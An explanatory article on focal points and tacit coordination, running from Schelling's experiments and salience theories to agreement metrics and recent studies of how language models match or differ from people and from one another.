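# Do language model agents find the same focal points as humans when they coordinate without communicating?

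## What is a focal point, and how do people coordinate without talking?

A focal point is an option that people converge on without communicating, because it stands out and each of them expects the others to notice that. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in the late 1950s to explain how people meet, divide things or limit a fight when they cannot or will not talk to each other. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied it since, mostly with simple games for small prizes. More recently, some of them have studied it in language models, because programs that run on these models increasingly act alongside people and one another, sometimes without being able to communicate first.

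In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) described a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have not agreed where to meet. He cannot simply predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she expects him to go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on. They need a place so obvious that each can be sure it is obvious to both. Schelling thought their chances were good, and certainly much better than if they wandered at random. He took this case first because it isolates the problem. His larger concern was with adversaries in a limited war, who may both want limits on the fighting but have no way to negotiate them. The couple and the adversaries both depend on tacit coordination, which means matching or fitting one's choice to another's without communicating.

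### Why the payoffs cannot settle it

The simplest version of the couple's problem is a pure coordination game, in which the players gain only if their choices match and do not care which choice they match on. Suppose two people each write down "heads" or "tails", and each wins one dollar if they wrote the same word. In the table, the first number in each cell is player 1's gain and the second is player 2's.

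| | Player 2 writes heads | Player 2 writes tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 writes heads | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 writes tails | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both players writing heads is an equilibrium, because whoever switches alone gets nothing instead of a dollar. Both writing tails is another, for the same reason. In a third, each player tosses a coin to decide what to write. Neither can do better by choosing differently, because their partner is equally likely to write either word, but the pair wins only half the time.

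So the theory excludes very little here, and no refinement based only on payoffs will help, because swapping the words "heads" and "tails" throughout the table leaves it unchanged. Whatever leads two people to the same word must come from the words themselves and what people know about them. Sitzia and Zheng (2019), in *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points*, call such features "payoff-irrelevant cues", which can be names, colours, symbols or positions on a page.

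Random choice succeeds less often when there are more options. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. If both choose at random, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 equally likely pairs, of which 100 are matches, so they win 1 time in 100. But people often choose 1, 50 or 100. If the members of a group chose only those three numbers and split evenly among them, two members would match 1 time in 3. That is more than thirty times the random rate, even though the members share only a sense of which numbers are worth considering and don't know which of the three is "right".

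### Schelling's questions

Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on what he admitted was an unscientific sample, usually of about 40 people. When he asked them to match on heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would have agreed about three times in four, compared with half the time if each had tossed a coin.

In his best-known question, Schelling asked people to meet someone in New York City without telling them where or when. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. He noted that the choice of station might reflect where he found his respondents, who were in New Haven, Connecticut, where trains run to Grand Central. When asked for any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1. Asked for an amount of money, 12 out of 41 wrote $1 million, and only 3 wrote a figure that was not a power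 of ten. When they had to divide $100 into two piles the same way as a partner, 36 out of 41 split it evenly. On a four-by-four grid, 24 out of 41 ticked the upper left corner, and all but 3 of the others ticked a square on the diagonal from that corner.

In one of his questions, two candidates, Jones and Robinson, had tied in a first ballot, and people were asked to vote with the majority in a second. He expected the tie to keep them from coordinating, but 16 of 18 voted for Jones, apparently because Jones was higher on the list. It is harder than it looks to write a set of options with nothing to distinguish them.

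A good focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. Schelling also gave people maps and asked them to imagine parachuting into the area and having to find a partner who had the same map. Most people went to the house when the map had one house and many crossroads, and to the crossroads when it had one crossroads and many houses. On one map with a single house, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who preferred crossroads picked four different ones and met nobody. Even if houses stand out more than anything else on a map, two people who each pick one of three equally striking houses have only a one-in-three chance of meeting. What counts as prominent also depends on the players. Schelling wrote that ordinary people lost in a circular area might head for its centre, but only people with mathematical training would think of meeting at the centre of gravity of an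 irregular one.

### Free choice and attempts to match

Schelling's figures leave a gap. Perhaps most people write "heads" whenever anyone asks for one or the other. In that case his respondents had a habit in common, and their efforts to match added nothing. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, closed the gap with a comparison group. Some participants answered open questions such as "Name any flower" with no reason to care what anyone else wrote. Others answered the same questions while trying to match a partner. Geurts (2015) lists the most common answers, from which these are taken:

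| Question | Answer | Free choice (%) | Trying to match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose | 35.2 | 66.7 |
| Any colour | Blue | 38.6 | 27.8 |
| | Red | 33.0 | 58.9 |
| Any year | 1990 | 6.8 | 61.1 |
| Any positive number | 7 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| | 1 | 4.5 | 40.0 |

The flower result is the least surprising, since roses were already the favourite and people trying to match tended to choose them. The most common colour changed from blue when people chose freely to red when they tried to match. The year and number results are more striking. Hardly anyone who chose freely wrote 1990, probably the current year when the participants answered, but three-fifths of those trying to match did. The share choosing the number 1 rose from under 5 percent to 40 percent, the same share that Schelling had found informally more than thirty years before. So habit cannot fully explain these choices, because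 on at least some questions people trying to match give an answer they would seldom give when choosing freely.

Mehta also interviewed players after games of this kind. *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination* (Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein, 2010) reports that most of them described trying to work out what their partner was thinking, drawing on culture they expected the partner to share, and following some rule. Much of the later theory is about how to distinguish these rather different activities.

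### Three kinds of salience

Salience is how much an option stands out to a given person, population or model. Mehta and colleagues distinguished three kinds, and the number question separates them well.

An option has primary salience if it comes to mind, or appeals, when a person has no one else to think about. The number 7 has more primary salience than 1. An option has secondary salience for a person who expects it to come to other people's minds. Someone who writes 7 because they think most people would say 7 is following secondary salience, whatever their own favourite is. An option has Schelling salience if it is picked out by a rule that would lead all the players to the same choice if they followed it. "Write your favourite number" is a poor rule because people have different favourites, and "write the largest number" fails because there is no largest number. "Write the smallest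 positive number" picks out only 1, which is presumably why so many people who would never name 1 as a favourite write it.

Experimenters study these differences by giving participants the same options with different instructions. Under "pick", participants choose freely, which measures primary salience. Under "guess", they predict what another person picked, which measures secondary salience. Under "coordinate", they try to match another person who is trying to match them. If the "coordinate" answers resemble the "guess" answers, secondary salience may be enough to explain how people coordinate, but if they differ, some other factor is involved.

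### Two explanations

Economists have two main accounts of what people do under the third instruction. The first starts from primary salience. A level-0 player ignores the partner and picks whatever comes to mind. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner and so gives the answer that level-0 players give most often. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner and so gives the same answer. In level-k models, each player expects a partner exactly one level below, while in cognitive hierarchy models, each expects some mixture of the lower levels. This difference hardly matters in a pure coordination game, because the best reply at every level is to copy the partner. Under both models, people who coordinate should choose much as people who guess do.

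The other account is team reasoning. A team reasoner asks which rule would serve both players best if both followed it, and then follows that rule, rather than starting with a prediction of what the partner will do. Team reasoning easily explains why players chose the number 1. A cognitive hierarchy has more trouble explaining it, because players who judged one another's free choices correctly would all have written 7. The philosophical weakness of team reasoning is that following the rule helps only if the partner follows it too, and a person who reasons strictly as an individual has no guarantee of that. Team reasoners avoid this problem by treating the choice as the pair's from the start, which departs from standard theories of rational choice.

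Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested the two accounts in two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. They included an odd one out that few people would pick for its own sake. Dutch participants chose from Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, where Mannheim is the only city that is not a national capital. Only 17 percent guessed that another person had picked Mannheim, but 44 percent chose it when trying to coordinate, as team reasoning predicts. English participants saw a similar list, with Calais as the odd one out among Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Most chose Paris instead, both when guessing (51 percent) and when trying to coordinate (61 percent), as cognitive hierarchy theory predicts.

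Bardsley and colleagues drew a cheerful conclusion from this. Within each place a large majority had found the same way of thinking about the problem, so people seem able to sense which way of thinking a situation calls for. The Dutch and English participants answered different lists, though, so nationality is only one candidate for what made the difference. (Researchers now put both question sets, Amsterdam and Nottingham, to language models as well.)

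A later experiment varied the options more systematically and had less encouraging results. In 2024 Gneezy and Rottenstreich, in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, gave undergraduates in San Diego sets of two American presidents and one Chinese city, and paid each player $5 if their choices matched. Participants first shuffled the options on cards, so that they couldn't coordinate by choosing the one at the top. The experimenters used some famous names and some obscure ones. They also added a fourth instruction, to find the option that was different from the others. The table gives the percentage who chose the Chinese city.

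| Options | Pick | Guess | Coordinate | Find the different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 48 | 46 | 64 | 87 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 27 | 16 | 22 | 80 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 40 | 51 | 38 | 92 |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 71 | 76 | 74 | 94 |

With three obscure names, many players saw that the city was the odd one out and chose it. When Lincoln and Washington appeared beside the same city, players split between the two presidents and matched about as often as if they had chosen at random. The city was still the odd one out, and four in five players found it when told to look for it. Famous names seem to lead people to think about popularity even when popularity cannot break the tie. The set with Shanghai does not easily fit either explanation, because players trying to coordinate still scattered even though both the guesses and the search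 for the odd one out favoured Shanghai.

These players may have overlooked the odd one out, or they may have seen it and doubted that their partners would act on it. The experiment cannot fully distinguish the two, because finding something on request is different from noticing it unprompted. Such doubt can be reasonable. Sitzia and Zheng retell an example from the economist Michael Bacharach in which two people must secretly mark the same wooden block out of 20. Two blocks are red and 18 are yellow, and one of the yellow blocks has a wavy grain that only a careful person will spot. Everyone sees the red blocks, but there are two of them, so a pair that goes for red matches half the time. If a partner notices the grain with probability *p* and then marks that block, and otherwise marks one of the red blocks at random, a player who has noticed the grain wins with probability *p* by marking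 the wavy block and (1 − *p*)/2 by marking a red one. The wavy block is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 1/3. Below that, the player does better by marking a red block, even though the wavy one is unique.

Schelling remarked that poets may do better than logicians at these games because players have to imagine a clue before they can reason about it. Sitzia and Zheng question this. They used a disc with two black sectors and three white ones, where the only unique sector is the white one between the two black ones. Groups of two found it more often than individuals did. The players who found it also coordinated better in other games with a slight conflict of interest (a larger conflict weakens focal points considerably). Finding the unique sector therefore seems to depend more on problem-solving skill than on poetic imagination. Bardsley and Ule (2017) write in *Focal points revisited*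 that it is well established that people can coordinate on focal points, but not firmly established how they do it.

### Four structural cues

A programmer who wants a machine to find focal points needs a method before economists settle this question, and may prefer one that doesn't require teaching the machine about things like roses and railway stations. *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions* (Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster, 2000) considers how automated agents could use focal points to coordinate when communication is scarce. It is the usual source for four cues that depend more on the structure of a set of options than on its subject.

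Uniqueness is having a property that no other option has, like the single house on a map of crossroads. The uniqueness complement is being the only option without a property that all the others share, like Mannheim, the only city on the Dutch list that is not a capital. Centrality is being in the middle. Zuckerman and colleagues report that most people choose the central square on a three-by-three grid. Extremeness is being at the end of a scale, and the standard example is the number 1, the smallest positive integer.

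These cues help describe what people choose, but they are not a theory of how people choose. They often conflict. Between 1 and 100, extremeness favours both 1 and 100 while centrality favours 50, so players still need some way to decide which cue to follow. Several cues can also favour the same option, which makes it hard to know which of them led people to choose it. Schelling's respondents ticked the upper left square of a four-by-four grid, which has no central square. That corner is both an extreme and the place where a reader of English begins. Zuckerman and colleagues include "firstness" in their own list of cues, which would cover that corner and Jones's win in the tied ballot. Structure offers little help in explaining why people choose heads over tails. One can say that heads has priority by custom, but as Zuckerman and colleagues point out, the same explanation would have served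 if most people had chosen tails.

Kraus and colleagues built an algorithm that two robots could use to choose the same object as a meeting point, and it succeeded in a very high percentage of cases. Zuckerman and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later called that result not very surprising, since two agents that run the same algorithm will arrive at the same place. It is harder to coordinate with a partner one did not design, especially a human.

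### Why a language model might share human expectations

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow instructions. A language model agent is a language model whose output can trigger actions, such as sending a message, running a program or making a move in a game. Aharon and colleagues give the example of a search and rescue operation in which a human commander, autonomous drones and language model planners must converge on one spot, perhaps the missing person's last known location, with little time to confer.

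Language model agents could plausibly find human focal points, because people wrote most of the text they are trained on, and that text records much of what people find obvious, such as roses and round numbers. It also contains many discussions of Schelling's own questions, so a model that answers "Grand Central Station, at noon" may be repeating a famous example rather than working out where a stranger would go. But a word's frequency in text is at best a guide to what comes to mind, and experiments with people show that matching can require something else, as with 1 and 7. A model also receives its options as a string of text, so the order of a list may affect its choice more than it would affect the choice of a person looking at a map. Aharon and colleagues caution against assuming that language models share the cultural and perceptual background on which people rely.

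## How can we measure whether people and models find the same options salient?

Researchers who want to know whether people and models share focal points put the same questions to both and compare the answers. Their usual score is the agreement rate, the probability that two randomly drawn players gave the same answer. (Many papers call it the coordination index.) If *n* players answer a question and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, then

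agreement rate = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the options. The first player drawn chose option *j* with probability *m*ⱼ/*n*. That player is now out of the pool, so the next one drawn also chose *j* with probability (*m*ⱼ − 1)/(*n* − 1). Schelling's 36 heads and 6 tails give (36 × 35 + 6 × 5)/(42 × 41), or about 0.75.

With large samples, it is simpler to square each option's share of the answers and add up the squares. In a small sample this slightly overstates agreement, because it counts each player as matching themselves. If 50 people give 50 different answers, the squares add up to 0.02, although the actual rate of agreement is zero.

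Random choice among *k* options gives an agreement rate of 1/*k*, so researchers often multiply the rate by *k* to get normalised agreement, which is 1 for random choice and 1.5 for Schelling's heads and tails. Its maximum is *k*, so a score of 2 means perfect agreement when there are two options but only 40 percent agreement when there are five. An open question such as "Name any flower" has no fixed number of options, so its agreement rate can't be normalised this way. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports the plain agreement rate for open questions put to 16 language models and 301 people.

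### Agreement within groups and between them

People may agree with one another, and models with one another, without people and models agreeing. Write *p* for the share of people who choose an option and *q* for the share of model runs that do, where a run is one separate request to a model with no memory of the others. Three sums over the options then describe the three possible pairings:

- human agreement = Σ *p*²
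- model agreement = Σ *q*²
- human–model agreement = Σ *pq*

Suppose 70 percent of people choose heads and 30 percent tails, while models choose heads 10 percent of the time and tails 90 percent.

| Pair | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.7² + 0.3² | 0.58 |
| Two model runs | 0.1² + 0.9² | 0.82 |
| A person and a model run | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.34 |

Two people agree more often than they would by tossing coins, and two model runs agree much more often, but a person and a model would agree less often than by tossing coins. If the models had instead chosen heads 90 percent of the time, they would still agree with one another 82 percent of the time, but they would agree with people 66 percent of the time. Agreement within each group therefore can't tell us how well the groups would coordinate with each other.

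That 0.66 is also higher than the 0.58 for two people. A model that reliably picks the human favourite matches a person more often than another person would. The best possible partner here would always choose heads and match 70 percent of the time, and a model that imitated the whole spread of human answers would do worse than that.

Low human–model agreement can mean that the groups have different favourites, or that people have no favourite. If people spread evenly over five options, any partner will match them one time in five. To distinguish these cases, we need to compare human–model agreement with how often people agree with each other.

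### Recovering human–model agreement from pooled answers

Some researchers pool answers from people and models and measure agreement in the pool. Aharon and colleagues sampled 50 answers from people, 50 from GPT-oss-120B (a downloadable OpenAI model) and 50 from the two combined. They reported how far normalised agreement in the combined sample differed from agreement among people alone.

A pooled score mixes all three kinds of pair. When people and models make up equal halves of the pool, an option's share is (*p* + *q*)/2, and the square of that is (*p*² + *q*² + 2*pq*)/4. Adding up over the options gives

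pooled agreement = ¼ human agreement + ¼ model agreement + ½ human–model agreement

The weights make sense, since a quarter of the pairs drawn from such a pool are two people, a quarter are two model runs and half are mixed. Rearranging gives the quantity of interest:

human–model agreement = 2 × pooled agreement − ½ (human agreement + model agreement)

In the example, the pool splits 40/60 between heads and tails, so pooled agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Doubling this and subtracting half the sum of 0.58 and 0.82 gives 1.04 − 0.70 = 0.34, as before. A reader who saw only the 0.52 might conclude that people and models coordinate slightly better than chance.

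The pooled score can be even more misleading. Suppose people spread evenly over five options while every model run picks the same one. Human agreement is 0.2, model agreement is 1 and human–model agreement is 0.2, so pooled agreement is 0.4. Normalised agreement doubles from 1 to 2 only because the model runs match each other, and a person is no more likely to match a model than to match another person. The small rise of 0.09 that Aharon and colleagues found for free choice on the Amsterdam questions could well have the same cause.

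The rule also works for averages over several questions, if all the scores cover the same questions, and for normalised scores, if each question has the same number of options. It doubles any sampling error in the pooled score, so an error of 0.03 becomes 0.06 in the result. If the shares for each option are available, multiplying them directly is better.

### What can distort a test

The order of the options strongly affects what models choose. Aharon and colleagues found that models often chose the first option on a list, sometimes explaining that another language model would probably do the same. They call this rule largely uninformative and say that people rarely use it. That seems a little harsh, since Schelling's voters apparently chose Jones over Robinson because his name came first. The rule works well if both players see the same list, but fails if they see different ones.

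To control for order, Aharon and colleagues asked each question 30 times in each of three random orders. This reduces the effect of order, but three orders are too few to remove it. Consider a model that always picks the first of five options. Two of its 90 runs have the same order about a third of the time, and then they always match. When the orders differ, the runs match only if the same option comes first in both, which happens one time in five on average. The model's expected agreement rate is therefore about 0.46, or 2.3 when normalised, which is higher than the averages of 1.85 and 2.18 for people trying to match on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. With a new random order for every run, the model's expected score would be 1, which is the right score for a player that ignores what the options are.

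Open questions avoid the problem, which is partly why Ballestero and colleagues chose them, but someone then has to decide which answers count as the same. The team corrected spelling by hand and used another language model, GPT-5, to merge plurals, abbreviations and alternative names, processing the human and model answers separately. This works for measuring agreement within each group. To measure human–model agreement, the merged names would also have to correspond across the groups, or a person's "soccer player" might fail to match a model's "footballer".

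Temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words, also affects the score. At an ordinary temperature, runs of a model that favours heads over tails by 51 to 49 would agree about half the time. At the lowest temperature, the model would nearly always answer heads, so its agreement rate would approach 1 even though its underlying preference was no stronger. In the earlier example, a lower temperature might push the models from 90 percent tails to 100 percent, raising agreement among them from 0.82 to 1 but lowering human–model agreement from 0.34 to 0.30. Ballestero and colleagues repeated their experiment at the lowest and highest temperatures with the 10 models that allowed it. The lowest temperature raised agreement between runs of the same model under every instruction, and the highest lowered it, though not by a statistically significant amount.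 At both temperatures, the models still matched their own copies more often than people matched one another.

A related mistake is to treat repeated runs of one model as a population. Fifty runs are more like one person answering fifty times, forgetting each answer, than like fifty people. More runs give a better estimate of that model's habits but no information about any other model's. When trying to match, the models that Ballestero and colleagues tested agreed with copies of themselves 72 percent of the time and with different models 53 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. The 72 percent figure is of little use to someone who doesn't know which model their partner runs on. Ballestero and colleagues also tried to make the runs more varied by telling each model that it was playing on behalf of a person with a given age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education, taken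 from their human participants. This moved the results closer to the human ones but didn't change the overall pattern.

The studies also differed in who the partner was. Bardsley and colleagues paired people with people, but when Aharon and colleagues gave the same questions to models, their standard "guess" and "coordinate" instructions described the partner as another LLM. A model that answers differently from people under those instructions may have different expectations about people, or it may be responding sensibly to a different partner. Aharon and colleagues also tried a "culture" instruction, in which they told the model that its partner was a person from Nottingham or Amsterdam and to consider what someone from there would like. Because this instruction changed two things at once, either could explain any improvement.

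Ballestero and colleagues changed only the description of the partner, which was another language model, an identical copy or a person. When models were trying to match, this changed their self-agreement by less than two percentage points on average, and the changes were not statistically significant. The models may still have adapted to their partner, because self-agreement can stay the same when a model switches from one favourite to another. If a model goes from choosing tails 90 percent of the time to choosing heads 90 percent of the time, its self-agreement stays at 0.82, while human–model agreement in the example nearly doubles. Only a comparison with human answers would show whether models adapt to a human partner.

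Small differences in wording can matter too. Ballestero and colleagues told models to "Think thoroughly before you answer" when the task was to match, but not when the choice was free. Some of the difference between the two conditions might therefore come from the extra thinking rather than the goal of matching.

A model that has memorised the usual answers to Schelling's questions could score well on human–model agreement but fail on a similar question about a town that no economist has written about. Ballestero and colleagues wrote their own instructions and collected human answers in November 2025, the same month they queried the models, so the models cannot have learned from those answers. But they asked for a colour, a flower and a positive number, and results for these questions have been in print since 1994. New questions with no published answers would be a stronger test, ideally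 alongside old questions altered so that the human favourite changes.

The human data are often the weaker side of the comparison. The Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments had around 50 participants. If 70 percent of 50 people choose heads, the 95 percent margin of error is about 13 percentage points. If models choose heads 10 percent of the time, human–model agreement could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.44, even if the model shares were known exactly. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that their human data reflect particular groups at particular times. Timing matters more for some questions than others. In the early 1990s, people trying to name the same year wrote 1990, but a model that gave that answer now would rarely match people today.

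Ballestero and colleagues recruited roughly 100 people for each instruction, all in the United States, because they wanted participants to share a culture. People recruited online may ask a language model for the answer, so the researchers disabled copying and pasting, hid instructions in the page to catch automated replies, and recorded when participants switched to another browser tab. Without such precautions, some answers attributed to people could come from models, making people and models appear to agree more than they do.

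### Using matching games to measure norms

Economists also use matching games to measure social norms, which are shared expectations about how people ought to behave. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced the method. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn a bonus if their rating matches what most other participants chose. This makes the survey a pure coordination game, so a participant who privately approves of an action that most people condemn has a reason to rate it as inappropriate.

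The bonus has a weakness because it rewards any match, whatever produced it. If one end of the scale stood out for an irrelevant reason, participants could all choose it and the experimenter would record a norm that did not exist. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tested this by adding a rival focal point. They put a face beside each rating, from a frown for "very socially inappropriate" to a broad smile for "very socially appropriate", and in one version they made the broadly smiling face larger than the others.

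They first checked whether the faces worked as focal points when all four were the same size. Only 32 percent of people said the broad smile stood out the most, and 42 percent named the deepest frown. Yet 78 percent of those trying to match chose the broad smile, some because they associated a happy face with winning money. When the smiling face was larger, 84 percent said it stood out and 88 percent chose it. Asking people what stands out is evidently not a reliable substitute for having them play the game.

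In the main experiment, 773 people in the United States rated the ways one person could divide $10 with a stranger who had no say. Most people agree that it is wrong to give the stranger less than half, and the faces had no detectable effect on these ratings. People agree much less about giving more than half. The share who rated giving away all $10 as "very socially appropriate" rose from 37 percent without faces to 53 percent with equal faces and 52 percent with the larger smile. Fallucchi and Nosenzo call the distortion small, though a shift of 15 points would matter to anyone studying that action. In the published version, Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2021) report two series of experiments with more than 3,000 people and conclude that the method is robust, especially where expectations are clear.

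The same method could measure whether people and models share expectations about which actions are acceptable, including in a conflict. A model's habit of choosing the first option might be mistaken for a firm norm, especially in unclear cases. Fallucchi and Nosenzo suggest adding the faces as a check on human ratings, since ratings that reflect a real norm should stay the same. For models, the simplest equivalent would be to reverse the scale and see whether the rating changes.

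## How well do language models coordinate with one another?

Language models match one another's answers much more often than people do, at least when a question has a fairly obvious answer. They are worse than people at avoiding one another's answers. They also often fail when a game allows several equally good conventions and gives no reason to prefer any of them. (A convention is a way of acting, such as what a signal means, that works only because others follow it and could have been different.)

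### Matching

Ballestero and colleagues asked people and models 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour, a disease or a month. Participants chose freely, tried to match a partner of their own kind, or tried to give a different answer from their partner's. The 16 models included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, and models from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families. All are now more than a year old. The table gives agreement rates in percent, averaged over the questions.

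| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 14 | 58 | 37 |
| Trying to match | 31 | 72 | 53 |
| Trying to differ | 3.5 | 27 | 9 |

Copies of a model agreed 44 points more often than people in free choice, before either group was trying to coordinate, and 41 points more often when trying to match. The instruction to match raised agreement by 17 points among people and by 14 among copies, although the copies had less room to improve. Three models agreed less often when they tried to match. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with itself fell from 89 percent in free choice to 79 percent, so its copies would have matched more often by giving their usual answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 had smaller drops.

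Trying to match changed the models' answers. When they chose a number freely, their most common answer was 7, and only 6 percent of answers were 1. When they tried to match, 79 percent were 1. Mehta and colleagues had found much the same switch in people. The models matched less often when choosing a letter of the alphabet. Half the answers were E, the most common letter in English text, and 46 percent were A, the first letter. Either rule would have worked if all the models had followed it, but with the answers split between the two, a pair drawn at random from the whole pool matches only about 47 percent of the time.

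An informal 2025 test of some stronger models had a broadly similar result. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each answered 75 short prompts and earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 matches out of a possible 4. The average for all five was about 1.7, so on average two models agreed about 43 percent of the time. They did well on concrete prompts such as "A capital in Europe", where Paris is the obvious answer, and worse on vague ones such as "A surprising word". They sometimes agreed even when a prompt had no striking example to choose, as when all five answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake.

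None of this shows whether the models would match people. Aharon and colleagues tested that by asking people and more than 20 models the same questions.

### Differing

Giving a different answer from a partner should be much easier than giving the same one. A player who picks one of the 26 letters at random will differ from any partner 25 times in 26. People in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues did about that well, giving the same answer only 3.5 percent of the time across the 12 questions, while copies of the same model did so 27 percent of the time.

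The letter question suggests why. When models tried to avoid their partner's letter, a third of their answers were Q, while no more than about 7 percent of people chose any one letter. Q is a sensible choice for a player who wants something unusual, but a partner who reasons the same way will choose it too. Similarly, when models had to name different cities, a third of their answers were either Kyoto or Ulaanbaatar. Trying to be obscure led them to the same focal points when they needed different answers.

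Models asked to give different answers from their copies usually stated that aim in the reasoning they wrote before answering. Ballestero and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify this reasoning, and the most common strategy was to look for something obscure. Strategic reasoning of this kind was 68 percentage points more common than when models chose freely, yet agreement between copies fell by only 31 points. So the models mostly understood the task but carried it out in the same way as their copies.

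The models also had plenty of answers to choose from. In a further test, each model listed up to 100 valid answers and then tried to pick one at random. Copies of the same model now agreed 12 percent of the time, down from 27 percent. Truly random choice from such lists would produce agreement about 2 percent of the time, so the models still favoured some answers, but they could clearly vary their answers more than they had unprompted.

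Some models were much better at differing than others. When trying to differ, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B agreed with their own copies only 11 or 12 percent of the time. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, generally did better than the rest. Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself 92 percent of the time both in free choice and when trying to match, and 93 percent when trying to differ. Even at the highest temperature, models did worse than people at differing. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy lowered agreement by an average of only 2 points, which was not statistically significant, although models without written reasoning improved substantially. Pairing different models lowered agreement more, to 9 percent.

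Newer models may have overcome this problem, though the evidence is a little odd. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 13 models each played single rounds of various games against a copy of themselves. The copies could not communicate, but each knew that its partner ran on the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for what the players would get in a Nash equilibrium where both use the same strategy. When the game rewarded the copies for choosing different actions, several small downloadable models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also did far better than the small models.

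Two copies with exactly the same information can't choose different actions more than half the time if they choose independently. If each picks the first of two actions with probability *p*, they choose differently with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. So something must have distinguished the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues describe querying them as Player 1 and Player 2, and a model could use those numbers to decide who takes which action. But they also write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, GPT-5.6 Luna found a convention for using the numbers, which is a form of tacit coordination, and most of the small models did not.

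The researchers also tested games between teams, with four to six agents in total. They used only the downloadable models because the two commercial ones would have cost too much. Results were much worse than in the two-player games. When each agent had three possible actions, nearly every model scored below the equilibrium in nearly every kind of game.

### A signal with no agreed meaning

Naming a colour is an easy test in one respect, because a player who says "blue" has at least a fair chance of matching. In some situations no guess is good, and a sensible player notices this and does something safer. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) built and adapted small games to test this and related abilities in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with an independently developed partner without having practised together or agreed on anything beforehand.

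The game they studied most closely is Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob is on the other side of a wall. Alice moves first and has these options:

- end the game, for a shared gain of 1
- remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, at a shared cost of 5
- turn on a light on Bob's side, for free
- leave the light off, also for free

Bob can then end the game for a shared gain of 0.5 or name the animal, which gains them 10 if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong.

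If Alice and Bob had agreed beforehand that the light means "cat", they could gain 10 every time. But they have not, and a light that means "dog" would work equally well. If Alice removes the wall, Bob can name the animal correctly, and they end with 10 − 5 = 5. Suppose instead that she signals with the light, and that Bob reads it as she intended with probability *p* and acts on his reading. On average they gain

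10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

which is more than 5 only if *p* is greater than 3/4. If both meanings seem equally natural, *p* is 1/2 and the signal is worth nothing on average. Alice should therefore pay to remove the wall unless she has good reason to think that Bob shares her convention.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob, and they gave the light opposite meanings. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning, "There is no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", and also considered removing the wall. It then decided that turning on the light, as the active choice, would usually correspond to the first animal in the list, the cat. GPT-5.2 treated the light as a kind of warning and concluded that it naturally meant "dog". It never considered the safe 0.5.

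Hayler and colleagues put each model in the same position 100 times. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light for "cat", so it could coordinate with itself. Other models had no settled convention, even between copies of the same model. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Playing as Bob, Qwen3-Max-Thinking took the light to mean "cat", so two copies of it would be right only when the animal was a cat. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three-quarters of the time and averaged 4.5 points when paired with itself. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall.

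Translating the instructions into German changed how some models played, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Qwen3-14B, for example, more often ended the game for 1 point instead of removing the wall. Translation can also disrupt conventions based on alphabetical order, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German. Two agents that both map the first animal to the first signal could therefore give the signals opposite meanings if one read the rules in English and the other in German. Hayler and colleagues note that this could happen to agents that visit the same website in different languages.

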